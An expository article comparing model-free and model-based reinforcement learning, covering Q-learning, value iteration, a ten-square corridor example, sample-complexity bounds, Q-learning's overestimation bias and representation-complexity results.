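# Model-free versus model-based control in learning agents: statistical efficiency against computational cost

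## Learning values by trial and error, or learning a model and planning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (a program, a robot, an animal) can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions. Its methods fall into two broad families. In model-free control, the agent stores how good each action has proved and picks the one with the best record, without predicting what will happen next. In model-based control, the agent has a model that predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action, and it uses the predictions to choose actions or to improve its rule for choosing them. This process is called planning, and it takes more computation but no new experience. A commuter who turns left at the church out of habit is relying on stored values, but if a road closes and she works out a new route from a map, she is planning with a model.

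Stored values are usually said to take little computation to use but a great deal of experience to learn, while a model lets an agent learn more from each experience but requires more computation. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, wrote that many model-free methods "make extremely inefficient use of the data they gather", though they also called the choice between the two approaches a matter of debate. Part of that debate is still open. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether model-free methods can learn from the fewest possible samples in every regime and still use less memory than model-based methods.

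### States, values and the Bellman equation

Both families start from the same description of a task, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, such as a position in a building or the condition of a patient. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward r(s, a) and arrives in a next state s′. The next state may be random, so P(s′ | s, a) denotes the probability of arriving in s′ after taking *a* in *s*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state, action, reward and next state from one step make up a sample.

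A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Policies are compared by the sum of the rewards they bring, with later rewards given less weight. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one of the same size. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

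A value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state, in which case the usual symbol is Q(s, a). For an agent that acts as well as possible from then on, these values satisfy the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. There is one such equation for each state-action pair, and only one set of values satisfies them all. An agent that has these values can act without planning ahead, by choosing the available action with the highest Q. But the agent does not know P at the start, and often does not know the rewards either.

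### Two ways to find the values

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard model-free method. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every real step it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose an entry is 2, the step gives a reward of 1, the best stored value in the next state is 5, and γ is 0.9. The value estimated from this sample is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.35. The right-hand side resembles the Bellman equation, except that it uses the next state that actually occurred instead of averaging over all possible ones. After the update, the agent can discard the sample. Kaelbling and colleagues give the conditions under which the table converges to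 the correct values: the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and α must shrink at a suitable rate. Convergence does not otherwise depend on how the agent behaves while it learns, but it can be slow.

The simplest model-based alternative is to estimate transition probabilities by counting how often the agent took action *a* in state *s* and how often each next state followed, then dividing the second count by the first. Hester and Stone (2011), in *Learning and Using Models*, work through an environment with two states and two actions, in which reaching state 1 pays +1 and reaching state 0 pays −1. After 50 steps, their agent has taken action 0 in state 0 twelve times and reached state 1 on eight of them. It therefore estimates the probability of reaching state 1 at 8/12, or 0.67, and the average reward at (8 − 4)/12, or 0.33. The estimated probabilities happen to be exactly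 right for one of the four state-action pairs and are close for the other three, where they would improve with more samples.

With a model, the agent can solve the Bellman equation by value iteration. It starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state-action pair, stores the results in the table and repeats. This works because, as Chen and colleagues show, each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth therefore takes at most 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and at most 459 when γ is 0.99, however many states there are. But each sweep takes more computation when there are more states. With S states and A actions, the table has S × A entries, and each entry needs a sum over as many as S next states. For 1,000 states and four actions, that makes four million terms per sweep, although the work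 falls sharply if each action can lead to only a few states. A single Q-learning update, by comparison, looks up four stored values for the next state.

Planning of this kind treats the estimated model as if it were correct. Planning can worsen the effects of model error, the gap between the model's predictions and what the environment does, because a search for the best plan favours plans whose results the model overestimates. OpenAI's *Kinds of RL Algorithms* (2018), part of a widely used introductory course, says the biggest challenge with learned models is that an agent can exploit the model's biases, so that it does well in the model but badly, sometimes terribly, in the real environment.

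### A ten-step corridor

A small example shows where the difference in experience comes from. An agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of ten squares, numbered 1 to 10, with a door beyond square 10. It can only step forward. Going through the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and every other step gives no reward. γ is 0.9, and all stored values begin at zero. Since nothing happens by chance, the best learning rate is 1, which means each update replaces the old value with the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square.

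In the first episode, the agent's first nine steps change no values, because each leads from one square with a value of zero to another. The tenth step gives a reward of 1, so the value of square 10 becomes 1. In the second episode, the first eight steps again change nothing. On the ninth, the agent moves from square 9 to square 10, and the value of square 9 becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode, square 8 gets a value of 0.81. Each episode extends the nonzero values back by one square, and in the tenth episode square 1 gets a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. By then the agent has taken 100 steps, and 90 of its 100 updates have changed nothing in the table.

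An agent that learns a model walks the corridor once. Those ten real steps are enough to record where each square leads and what reward it gives, and the rest is computation. If the agent sweeps through its table from square 1 to square 10, each sweep moves the value back by one square, as each episode did for Q-learning, so it needs ten sweeps of ten updates. If it starts at the door and works backwards, each square's successor already has the correct value when that square is updated, so it needs only ten updates.

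| Method | Real steps | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 100 | 100 |
| Model, sweeping forwards from square 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Model, sweeping backwards from the door | 10 | 10 |

With forward sweeps, the model saves no computation. It replaces 90 real steps with simulated ones, which is worthwhile if real steps are slow, expensive or dangerous, but not if they are quick, cheap and safe. Sweeping backward reduces the computation, and the agent can do this because it knows which square leads to which.

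The comparison is a little unfair to model-free learning, because much of the waste comes from updating one step at a time rather than from lacking a model. Kaelbling and colleagues describe versions of Q-learning that also adjust states the agent visited several steps earlier. A version that adjusted every state visited in the episode would learn all ten values at the end of the first episode. Experience replay, in which the agent stores its real samples and learns from them again, would do equally well here if the agent replayed the ten samples in reverse order.

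The agent in the corridor also doesn't have to search for the reward. Kaelbling and colleagues reproduce an environment from Whitehead (1991) in which an agent that moves at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal even once, where *n* measures the environment's size. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs on the order of n² steps. For n = 20, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million. A Q-learning agent can get much the same effect as this optimism without a model, by starting with high values in its table. Hester and Stone point out that a model also lets the agent plan a route of several steps to a place where the model is still uncertain.

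If the floor were slippery and a step forward sometimes failed, a learning rate of 1 would be a bad choice, because each update would erase everything but the latest outcome. Q-learning would have to average over many visits, and the model would need counts from many visits too, so a single walk would no longer be enough for either.

A table treats every square as a separate case, so an agent that has crossed a thousand identical squares has learned nothing about the next one. In large problems, tables take up impractical amounts of memory and waste experience, so designers replace them with functions, such as neural networks, that generalise by giving similar outputs for similar states. The guarantees of convergence that hold for tables are then lost. Kaelbling and colleagues cite simple examples in which value iteration with such functions produces errors that grow without limit, and later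 experiments in which modified versions of the same examples converged.

The pattern in the corridor also holds in a larger maze. Kaelbling and colleagues report results for three methods on a grid of 3,277 cells, again without chance, in which all three agents assumed that any unvisited cell was a goal. Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to converge, with one update per step. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, builds a model as it goes and follows each real step with extra updates at randomly chosen points in the model. It needed 62,000 real steps and about 3.1 million updates. Prioritized sweeping directs its extra updates to the states whose values are most likely to have changed, and so works backwards from unexpected results. It needed 28,000 real steps and about a million updates, which is about a nineteenth of the experience that Q-learning used and roughly twice the computation.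 A single maze with no randomness cannot establish a general exchange rate between experience and computation, but the results suggest that the amount of computation planning requires depends heavily on where the agent directs its updates.

### What "efficient" can mean

Which of those three methods was the most efficient depends on what is scarce. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) judge an algorithm on three quantities: the experience it takes to learn to behave well, the operations it performs per step, and the memory it occupies. The operations can usefully be divided into computation that the agent can do during training and computation that it must do when choosing an action. That gives four measures, and a method can do well on one and very badly on another.

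Learning a model is supposed to reduce the number of samples an agent needs, but Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) give intuitions both for and against this in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*. A model-based agent gets more supervision, since every step shows it which state came next, even when there is no reward. Yet a model usually has more parameters to estimate, and the agent may spend effort learning details of the environment that don't affect which action is best. Chen and colleagues note that an agent can also often reuse a learned model for a new task without further interaction with the environment, a benefit that sample counts on a single task leave out.

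Storing action values takes less memory than storing a full transition model. With S states and A actions, a table of action values has S × A entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has S × S × A. For 1,000 states and four actions, the tables have 4,000 and four million entries. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin and colleagues (2018) list lower memory use as one reason for the success of model-free methods, but they put more weight on flexibility, meaning that it is often easier to specify a form for a value function or a policy than for an entire environment.

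An agent that plans can do the computation during training or when it chooses an action. If it runs value iteration in advance and stores the result, it chooses actions by looking them up, exactly as a Q-learning agent does. Other agents plan afresh at every step. In model-predictive control, the agent computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed window, carries out the first, discards the rest and starts again. Planning at every step can require a great deal of computation. Hester and Stone describe sparse sampling, a method that estimates the value of an action by drawing C possible next states from the model, trying every one of the A actions in each of them, and continuing in this way to a depth of *h* steps. Its running time grows as (A × C)ʰ. With two actions, five draws and a depth of ten, one decision takes about ten billion operations, whereas a table lookup compares two numbers.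 Later methods, such as the tree search in game-playing programs, reduce the computation by concentrating on promising actions, but they still have to simulate futures before every move.

Limited time can therefore favour either approach. A team running a clinical trial with few patients has little time to gather experience and needs to learn as much as it can from each sample, which favours a model. A controller that must issue fifty commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each one, which favours stored values. A robot can face both pressures, because wear and the need for supervision limit how many samples it can collect, and it must also act quickly enough to avoid falling. Hester and Stone describe one way to handle this, in which learning the model, planning and acting run as three parallel threads and the robot always acts on the latest policy available. This removes the pauses but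 doesn't reduce the computation, so if planning is slow, the robot spends more of its time acting on an out-of-date policy.

### Where model-free ends

Researchers also disagree about which agents count as model-free and which as model-based. Strehl and colleagues found it hard to state a firm rule. Their intuition was that model-based algorithms retain some information about transitions, whereas model-free ones keep only values. They chose what they called a "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive, definition", under which an algorithm is model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than S²A, the space needed to store the whole decision process.

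Theorists have kept this definition. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents it as the explicit definition in the theory. Chen and colleagues also use it, specifying that the memory must stay small however many samples the agent collects. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies policies meant to work even when the environment differs from the one that supplied the data, lists memory proportional to S × A among its main results.

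A memory limit is easy to check in a proof, but using it to define model-free agents classifies some of them oddly. The corridor agent with a model stores one next square for each square, ten facts in all, which is no more than the ten values that Q-learning stores. An algorithm designed only for environments without chance could always keep its model that compact, so it would count as model-free even though it plans with a model at every step. A Q-learning agent that saves every sample for replay can eventually exceed the limit and no longer count as model-free, although it never predicts the next state.

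Sun and colleagues object that the memory rule suits only tables and is of little use for agents that use neural networks or other functions. They instead define a model-free algorithm by what it can observe. It never sees the state directly, only the scores that a set of candidate functions, such as possible value functions, assigns to the actions in that state. For a table, the set contains every possible value function, so the scores are enough to identify the state and the restriction hides nothing from the algorithm. With a narrower set, two different states can produce the same scores, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart. The definition allows lower bounds on the experience needed to be proved for a whole class of methods. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes some algorithms that people call model-free.

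People who build systems tend to ask a more practical question, which is whether the agent uses a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. OpenAI uses this test. By this test, the game-playing program AlphaZero is model-based because it searches ahead using the rules of the game, even though it also has a learned policy. An agent that trains its policy entirely on simulated experience is model-based too, even if the finished policy acts without predicting anything. OpenAI warns that agents are hard to classify neatly because designers combine the parts so freely.

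Psychologists cannot directly observe whether an animal uses stored values or a model, so they look at how its behaviour changes. Suppose that square 1 of the corridor also has a side exit with a reward of 0.2, and that the agent has learned this. It prefers the corridor, which has a value of 0.39. Now someone places the agent on square 10 and lets it discover that the door no longer gives a reward. One-step Q-learning changes the value of square 10 to zero and leaves the other nine unchanged. Back on square 1, the agent still has the value of 0.39 stored for the corridor, and it will walk down it nine times without reward before that value is gone. An agent with a model corrects one reward, recomputes and takes the side exit at once. Psychologists take this kind of immediate adjustment as the sign of model-based control. It is central to the account of the brain's two systems that Daw, Niv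 and Dayan gave in 2005, in which one system uses stored values, which need little computation but are inflexible, and the other uses search, which is flexible but needs a lot of computation.

The behavioural test depends on timing as well as mechanism. A Dyna agent passes only if it makes enough planning updates between the discovery on square 10 and its next choice on square 1, even though it has the same model in memory whether it passes or fails. By OpenAI's standard, it is model-based in either case. Results from these literatures therefore can't be combined without checking which definition each one uses. For example, a proof that a model-free algorithm learns from few samples applies to algorithms with small memories, and it does not show that an agent that never predicts the next state will adjust when a reward changes.

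## Proofs about how much experience each approach needs

Theorists compare the two approaches by how many samples an agent needs before it will almost certainly act nearly as well as possible, whatever its environment. The most complete results are for tabular problems in which the agent can choose any state and action, as often as it likes, and sample a next state from the real environment. Chen and colleagues call this access a generative model, or simulator. It is artificial, since a robot learning to cross a building cannot start each step in any room it chooses, but it lets theorists study how an agent learns from its observations without also considering how it reaches informative states.

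### The lower limit

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee a good policy in every environment, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so SA is the number of state-action pairs, and 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. The error ε is the most by which the policy's total discounted reward may fall short of the best possible from any starting state. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms. Chen and colleagues credit the first proof to Azar and colleagues, who published it in 2013.

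With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward can be at most 100, so ε = 1 allows an error of 1% of the maximum. The formula then gives 100³, or a million, samples for each state-action pair, and four billion in total for 1,000 states and four actions. Halving ε quadruples the number. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows with the cube of the horizon, partly because the largest possible value also grows with the horizon, which makes the same ε a smaller fraction of it. If the error is instead fixed at 1% of the maximum, the requirement grows only in proportion to the horizon, from 100,000 samples per pair at a horizon of 10 to a million at a horizon of 100.

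Chen and colleagues explain the limit with an environment that has two states and one action. State 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step. At each step there, the agent has a small chance of moving to state 2, which gives no reward and has no exit. With γ = 0.99 and a 0.337% chance of moving, state 1 is worth 75. With a 0.300% chance, it is worth about 77. An agent that must know the value to within 1 has to tell these two environments apart, and its only evidence is how often it moves to state 2. After 25,000 samples from state 1, the difference between the two chances is only about one standard error of the measured frequency, so the agent needs several times as many samples to be confident.

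The same reasoning produces the third power. The chance of falling must be on the order of 1−γ, because with a larger chance the agent would seldom stay long enough for the horizon to matter. A change on the order of (1−γ)²ε in that chance is then enough to change the value by ε. The number of samples needed to detect a small change in the frequency of a rare event is roughly the event's probability divided by the square of the change. Here that is (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 1/((1−γ)³ε²). To account for the number of states and actions, Chen and colleagues construct a family of environments that differ only in which action is slightly safer in one of the states. An agent cannot tell which of these environments it is in unless it samples every state-action pair about that many times.

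### Why a rough model is enough

An agent can reach this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, by estimating transition probabilities from counts and planning as if the estimates were correct. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for every level of error better than guessing.

The result is surprising because a full model has S²A entries, while the limit grows only with SA. With a million states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1,000 samples per state-action pair, or four billion in all, for a model with four trillion entries. For each pair, the agent must estimate a million probabilities from a thousand samples, so at most a thousand of those estimates can be above zero. At least 99.9% of the model's entries are therefore zero, including many whose true probability is above zero.

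Planning tolerates this because the Bellman equation uses the probabilities only to average the values of the possible next states. With estimated probabilities, that average is the average value of the thousand sampled next states. Its accuracy depends on the number of samples and how much the values vary. In the example, values lie between 0 and 10, so the standard error of each average is at most 5/√1000, or about 0.16, whether there are a thousand states or a million.

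These errors can add up over the horizon. An error of 0.16 at every step could come to about 1.6 over ten steps, and a proof that allows for this worst case requires experience that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, one power more than the lower limit. Chen and colleagues remove the extra factor by showing that the steps cannot all be so uncertain. With suitable discounting, the variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is limited because the total reward always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

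A harder problem is that the agent uses the same samples to build the model and to pick the policy that looks best in it. The values being averaged therefore depend on the samples, which the argument about averages assumes they do not. For each state, Chen and colleagues build a copy of the model that ignores the samples from that state and gives the state a fixed payoff instead. Values in the copy cannot depend on the ignored samples, and with the right payoff they equal the values in the full model. Only the right payoff still depends on those samples, and because it is a single number, a fine grid of possible payoffs is enough to cover it.

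Earlier proofs worked only when data were plentiful. As Chen and colleagues recount, the 2013 proof that planning reaches the limit required at least S²A/(1−γ)² samples in total, more than the number of entries in the model. Agarwal and colleagues later reduced this to SA/(1−γ)², and Li and colleagues to SA/(1−γ), which is about 100 samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.99. With fewer samples than that, no method can reliably do better than guessing. Li and colleagues' proof needed a small trick, such as adding tiny random amounts to the rewards so that no two policies tied. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that planning works without the trick.

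In this setting, then, the tendency of planning to exploit a model's mistakes increases the number of samples needed by at most constant and logarithmic factors. This is partly because every state-action pair has the same number of samples, so a plan can't look good merely because it relies on actions the agent has hardly tried.

### Why plain Q-learning needs more

In the worst case, plain Q-learning needs more samples than the limit. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) studied a version that draws one new sample for every state-action pair in each iteration and updates the whole table at once. They proved that on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough to bring every stored value within ε of the correct one, and they constructed a problem in which Q-learning needs this fourth power of the horizon. The best earlier proofs had given a fifth power, and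 Wainwright had argued from simulations in 2019 that the worst case was at least a fourth power. At γ = 0.99, the fourth power is 100 times the third, ignoring constants.

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its update takes the maximum of uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 75, and each estimate is too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 76 in three of the four combinations and 74 in the fourth, so it averages 75.5 even though each estimate is unbiased. Q-learning uses this maximum as its estimate of the next state's value.

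In the problem that Li and colleagues constructed, this small bias grows. There are four states:

- State 0 pays nothing and has no exit.
- State 1 offers two identical actions. Each pays 1 and then either leaves the agent in state 1, with probability p, or drops it into state 0.
- State 2 is the same as state 1 but has only one action.
- State 3 pays 1 at every step for ever.

With γ = 0.99, p is about 0.997, and the four states are worth 0, 75, 75 and 100. Since the agent nearly always stays in state 1, an overestimate there becomes part of the target for the next update of the same state. Taking the maximum then adds the bias again. If the noise stayed the same, the stored values would rise until they were too high by about 74 times the original bias, or 37 for a bias of 0.5.

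The agent can shrink the noise by using a smaller learning rate, but it then learns more slowly. A rough calculation shows how this trade-off leads to the fourth power of the effective horizon. To keep the accumulated bias below ε, the learning rate must be on the order of (1−γ)³ε², which is the constant rate that Li and colleagues give. The error in the initial values then fades after roughly 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations, which is the effective horizon divided by the learning rate. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the learning rate is about one in a million and the agent needs about 100 million iterations.

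If there is only one action, there is no maximum to take, so this bias doesn't arise. The learning rate can then be larger by a factor of the effective horizon, and the experience required grows only with the third power of that horizon. Li and colleagues proved that Q-learning reaches the lower limit in this case, where it is estimating the value of a fixed policy. Their hard problem includes state 2, which has one action, because learning rates that are too small or too large cause large errors there that are not caused by this bias. As a result, no constant rate, nor the standard shrinking rate they studied, avoids the result. State 3 only simplifies the proof.

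This result concerns the accuracy of the values, not the quality of the agent's decisions. Every policy is optimal in the hard problem, because the only choice is between two identical actions. The overestimate would do harm if the agent also had to choose between entering state 1 and taking something worth slightly more than 75. The factor of 100 is also uncertain. The lower bound for Q-learning is weaker by the square of the logarithm of the number of iterations, which is about 190 for a million iterations and 340 for 100 million. Both exceed 100, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a gap at γ = 0.99, although it does guarantee one as the horizon grows. Wainwright's simulations are better evidence that the gap appears at ordinary horizons.

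Model-free methods can avoid the extra factor. Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Wainwright proposed in 2019, works in stages. At the start of each stage, the agent freezes a copy of its value table and uses a large batch of samples to accurately estimate the full Bellman update of that copy. It then uses each new sample only to estimate how the update differs between the frozen table and the current one. This estimate is much less noisy because the two tables are close. The agent stores a few tables of action values and no transition probabilities.

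According to Li and colleagues, this method reaches the third power when ε is below 1. The table shows how much experience each method needs for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The figures for planning are for policy quality, and those for the two forms of Q-learning are for the accuracy of the values.

| Method | Samples per state-action pair | Largest error the guarantee covers |
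|---|---|---|
| Planning with an estimated model | 1 million | 100 (every possible error) |
| Plain Q-learning | 100 million | 100 (every possible error) |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1 million | 1 |

When the values must be very accurate, learning without a model need not take more samples than planning with one. But the guarantee for planning also applies to agents with little data. It starts at about 100 samples per state-action pair, while the guarantee for variance-reduced Q-learning starts at about a million. Accurate values also don't ensure an equally good policy, because an agent that relies on slightly wrong values can make a slightly wrong choice at every step. Li and colleagues list another variance-reduced method, by Sidford and colleagues, whose guarantee covers the policy itself, again for errors of up to 1.

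The best-known remedy for overestimation is double Q-learning, which keeps two tables and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate its value. In 2021, Li and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs fewer samples than plain Q-learning.

Planning needs fewer samples here, but it does not obviously need less computation. Li and colleagues estimate that planning takes about as many sweeps as the effective horizon, with each sweep going through every recorded sample. The total is on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) operations. Plain Q-learning uses each sample only once but needs more samples by a factor of the effective horizon, so it makes about the same number of updates. As in the corridor with forward sweeps, the model replaces real steps with computed ones, and the total work stays roughly the same.

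### Exploring, and learning from a fixed record

Most agents cannot sample at will, and have to reach a state before they can learn about it. Li and colleagues also analysed plain Q-learning in this setting, where the agent learns from a single unbroken stream of experience. The experience required still grows with the fourth power of the horizon, but 1/μ replaces the number of state-action pairs, SA, where μ is the share of steps the agent spends on the pair it visits least. If the agent visits 4,000 pairs equally often, 1/μ is 4,000 and the requirement stays the same. It becomes 250 times as large if the rarest pair comes up once in a million steps. A further term accounts for the time the stream takes to become nearly independent of where it started.

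Better methods direct their own exploration. Theorists usually judge them by regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over all its episodes compared with always following the best policy. An agent with low regret has also found a good policy, and Chen and colleagues show that picking one of its past policies at random is enough to obtain one. For episodes of H steps, where H takes the place of the effective horizon, the best achievable regret corresponds to about SAH³/ε² episodes.

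Model-based methods reach this rate through optimism. The agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, larger for actions it has seldom tried, and then plans with the raised values. The bonus shrinks as an action is repeated, so the agent keeps choosing only actions that prove good. The method that Jin and colleagues published in 2018 adds similar bonuses to Q-learning without keeping a model, so it needs much less memory. Its regret is within a factor of √H of the best possible. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of that factor, so the method needs about H times as many.

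An agent that learns from a fixed record, such as the files of past patients, cannot explore. Chen and colleagues note that the record may cover some actions poorly, and that the people or programs that produced it may have acted very differently from the policy the agent should learn. Such an agent should be pessimistic, subtracting a margin from its estimates where an exploring agent would add a bonus. Suppose one treatment has an average result of 0.70 over 10,000 patients and another has 0.80 over four patients, and the margin is one divided by the square root of the number of patients. The margins are then 0.01 and 0.5. An optimistic agent compares 0.71 with 1.30 and tries the second treatment, which is sensible if it can learn from the outcome. A pessimistic agent compares 0.69 with 0.30 and chooses the first. Without the margin, planning would favour whichever treatment happened to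 do well in the record.

Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the best possible rate under all three kinds of access, even when data are very scarce. They regard the limits for tabular problems as settled in several major settings, but not all. The theorems about model-free methods apply to particular algorithms. Plain Q-learning provably falls short of the best possible rate, but nobody has proved that every method with a small memory must do so, or found one that reaches that rate at every level of error.

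### Beyond tables

When states vary continuously, S is infinite and these formulas no longer apply. One of the simplest continuous problems is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering. The state is a list of *n* numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise. The agent tries to minimize a quadratic function of the state and action. Tu and Recht (2019) compared the two approaches on this problem in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

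The first comparison is on policy evaluation, which means estimating the value function of a fixed policy. The model-based method fits the linear dynamics to the data and computes the value function from them. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly. In the limit of many samples, the model-based method needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, sometimes by a factor of at least *n*.

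Counting equations suggests why, although it is not the proof. The state of a small drone might consist of 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. Under a fixed policy, the linear dynamics have 12 × 12 = 144 unknown coefficients, and each step supplies 12 equations, one for each number in the next state. Without noise, 12 steps could be enough to find the coefficients. A quadratic value function has fewer unknown coefficients, 78, but the agent would need at least 78 steps to find them because each step supplies only one equation, which links the cost of that step to the values before and after it.

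Tu and Recht also compared a model-based method with policy gradient for finding a good policy on a simple family of these problems. Policy gradient is a model-free method that adjusts the policy in whichever direction trial runs suggest will improve performance. The model-based method estimates the dynamics and then uses the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. It needed fewer samples, by several factors of the number of state and action variables. The gap remained when policy gradient used common baselines, which are quantities subtracted from the results of trial runs to reduce noise. These results assume that the environment is linear, and they apply as the number of samples becomes large. They also concern specific model-free algorithms, so they do not rule out better ones.

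Sun and colleagues proved a much larger gap, for a wider class of model-free algorithms, using factored environments. In these, the state consists of many variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, but if each variable depends on three others, 30 × 2³ = 240 probabilities fully describe the effect of an action. An agent that learns a model can estimate the rule for each variable separately and use every step to improve all 30 estimates. The optimal value function may not divide up this way, because how much one variable matters for future reward can depend on all the rest. For a family of such environments, Sun and colleagues proved that their model-based algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the horizon, while every algorithm that is model-free in their sense needs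 a number that grows exponentially.

That result depends on three assumptions. First, the model-based agent starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, so it already knows that the environment is factored. Second, the model-free agent cannot recover the separate variables from the scores it sees in place of the state. If it could, as it could with a table, the argument would fail. Third, the comparison counts episodes but not the computation needed to search through the candidate models. The theorem establishes that knowing an environment's structure can save an agent an enormous amount of experience, and that a model can be a much better way to express that knowledge than a value function.

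### What the proofs cannot show about neural networks

None of these theorems predicts how many samples a neural network will need. There are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades of grey, so a bound proportional to the number of states is useless for an agent that learns from a camera. Such an agent depends on its network's ability to generalise, which the tabular proofs do not account for.

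The two approaches also fail differently when networks replace tables. A table can represent any environment, so the error in a tabular model shrinks towards zero as the agent collects samples. A network that cannot represent the true dynamics will have some error however much data it is trained on, and planning may favour actions that the model wrongly predicts will do well. A value network may likewise be unable to represent the correct values. The theorems for tables do not establish which of these errors will be larger.

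Worst-case results can also be far from what happens on an ordinary problem. Chen and colleagues give two guarantees for the same algorithm on a problem with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The worst-case bound on regret grows with √(AT), where A is the number of actions and T is the number of choices. The other bound depends on how far each action's average reward is below the best, and grows only with the logarithm of T. For two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.5 and a million choices, the first formula gives about 1,400 and the second about 28, ignoring constant factors. The method with the better worst-case guarantee can therefore perform worse on a particular problem.

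The theorems about plain Q-learning describe an agent that uses each sample once and discards it, but agents with neural networks commonly store samples and replay them. When values are kept in a table, replay can remove Q-learning's need for more samples than a model-based agent. If a Q-learning agent keeps replaying a fixed record that covers every state-action pair, with suitably shrinking learning rates, its values converge to exactly those that planning would produce with a model estimated from counts in the same record. This happens because drawing at random from the stored outcomes of an action in a given state is the same as drawing from the model's estimated probabilities. Part of the gap in the proofs therefore comes from discarding samples, not from lacking a model. The equivalence does not hold in general with neural networks, because a value network and a model network trained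 on the same record can generalise differently to states outside it.

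## Proofs about what an agent has to store

Limited memory is a reason to use a model only if the environment's rules compress better than its values or its best actions do. Without compression, as when an agent uses tables, a full model needs far more entries than the action values do. The common argument that models save memory therefore depends on examples like chess, whose rules fit on a page because one sentence about bishops covers every position with a bishop in it. Nobody knows a similarly short rule for the best move, and a list of the best moves would fill more books than anyone could print.

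A function's representation complexity is the size of the smallest formula, circuit or neural network that can express it. An agent that has to choose among functions with higher representation complexity usually needs more samples to find the right one.

### Simple rules with complicated values

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) starts with what is in effect a puzzle about *n* switches, each on or off. At each step the agent picks two switches and flips both, or picks the same one twice, which changes nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with all the switches off. Thirty switches have about a billion possible states, but these few sentences describe the rules completely.

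The values are harder to describe. Flipping two switches changes the number that are on by two or leaves it the same, so an agent that starts with an odd number on can never turn them all off, and its state has a value of zero. If the number is even, the agent can always succeed. To compute a state's value, the agent has to work out whether the number is even, which depends on every switch.

Zhu and colleagues measure complexity by the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, in which a signal may pass through only a fixed number of gates. Under that limit, the circuit for the rules grows polynomially with *n*, while the circuit for the exact values grows exponentially. They extend the result to a larger class of problems, nearly all of which have simple transitions and rewards but complex optimal action values.

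The gap depends heavily on the limit. A program that checks the switches one at a time only has to remember whether the count so far is even. Feng and Zhong (2023) write in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that the separation "may not be deemed significant". The agent also doesn't need the exact values. It can score each move by how many switches the move turns off minus how many it turns on, which depends only on the two switches involved, and always choose the move with the highest score. That policy is optimal, so a model-free agent could solve this puzzle with very little memory.

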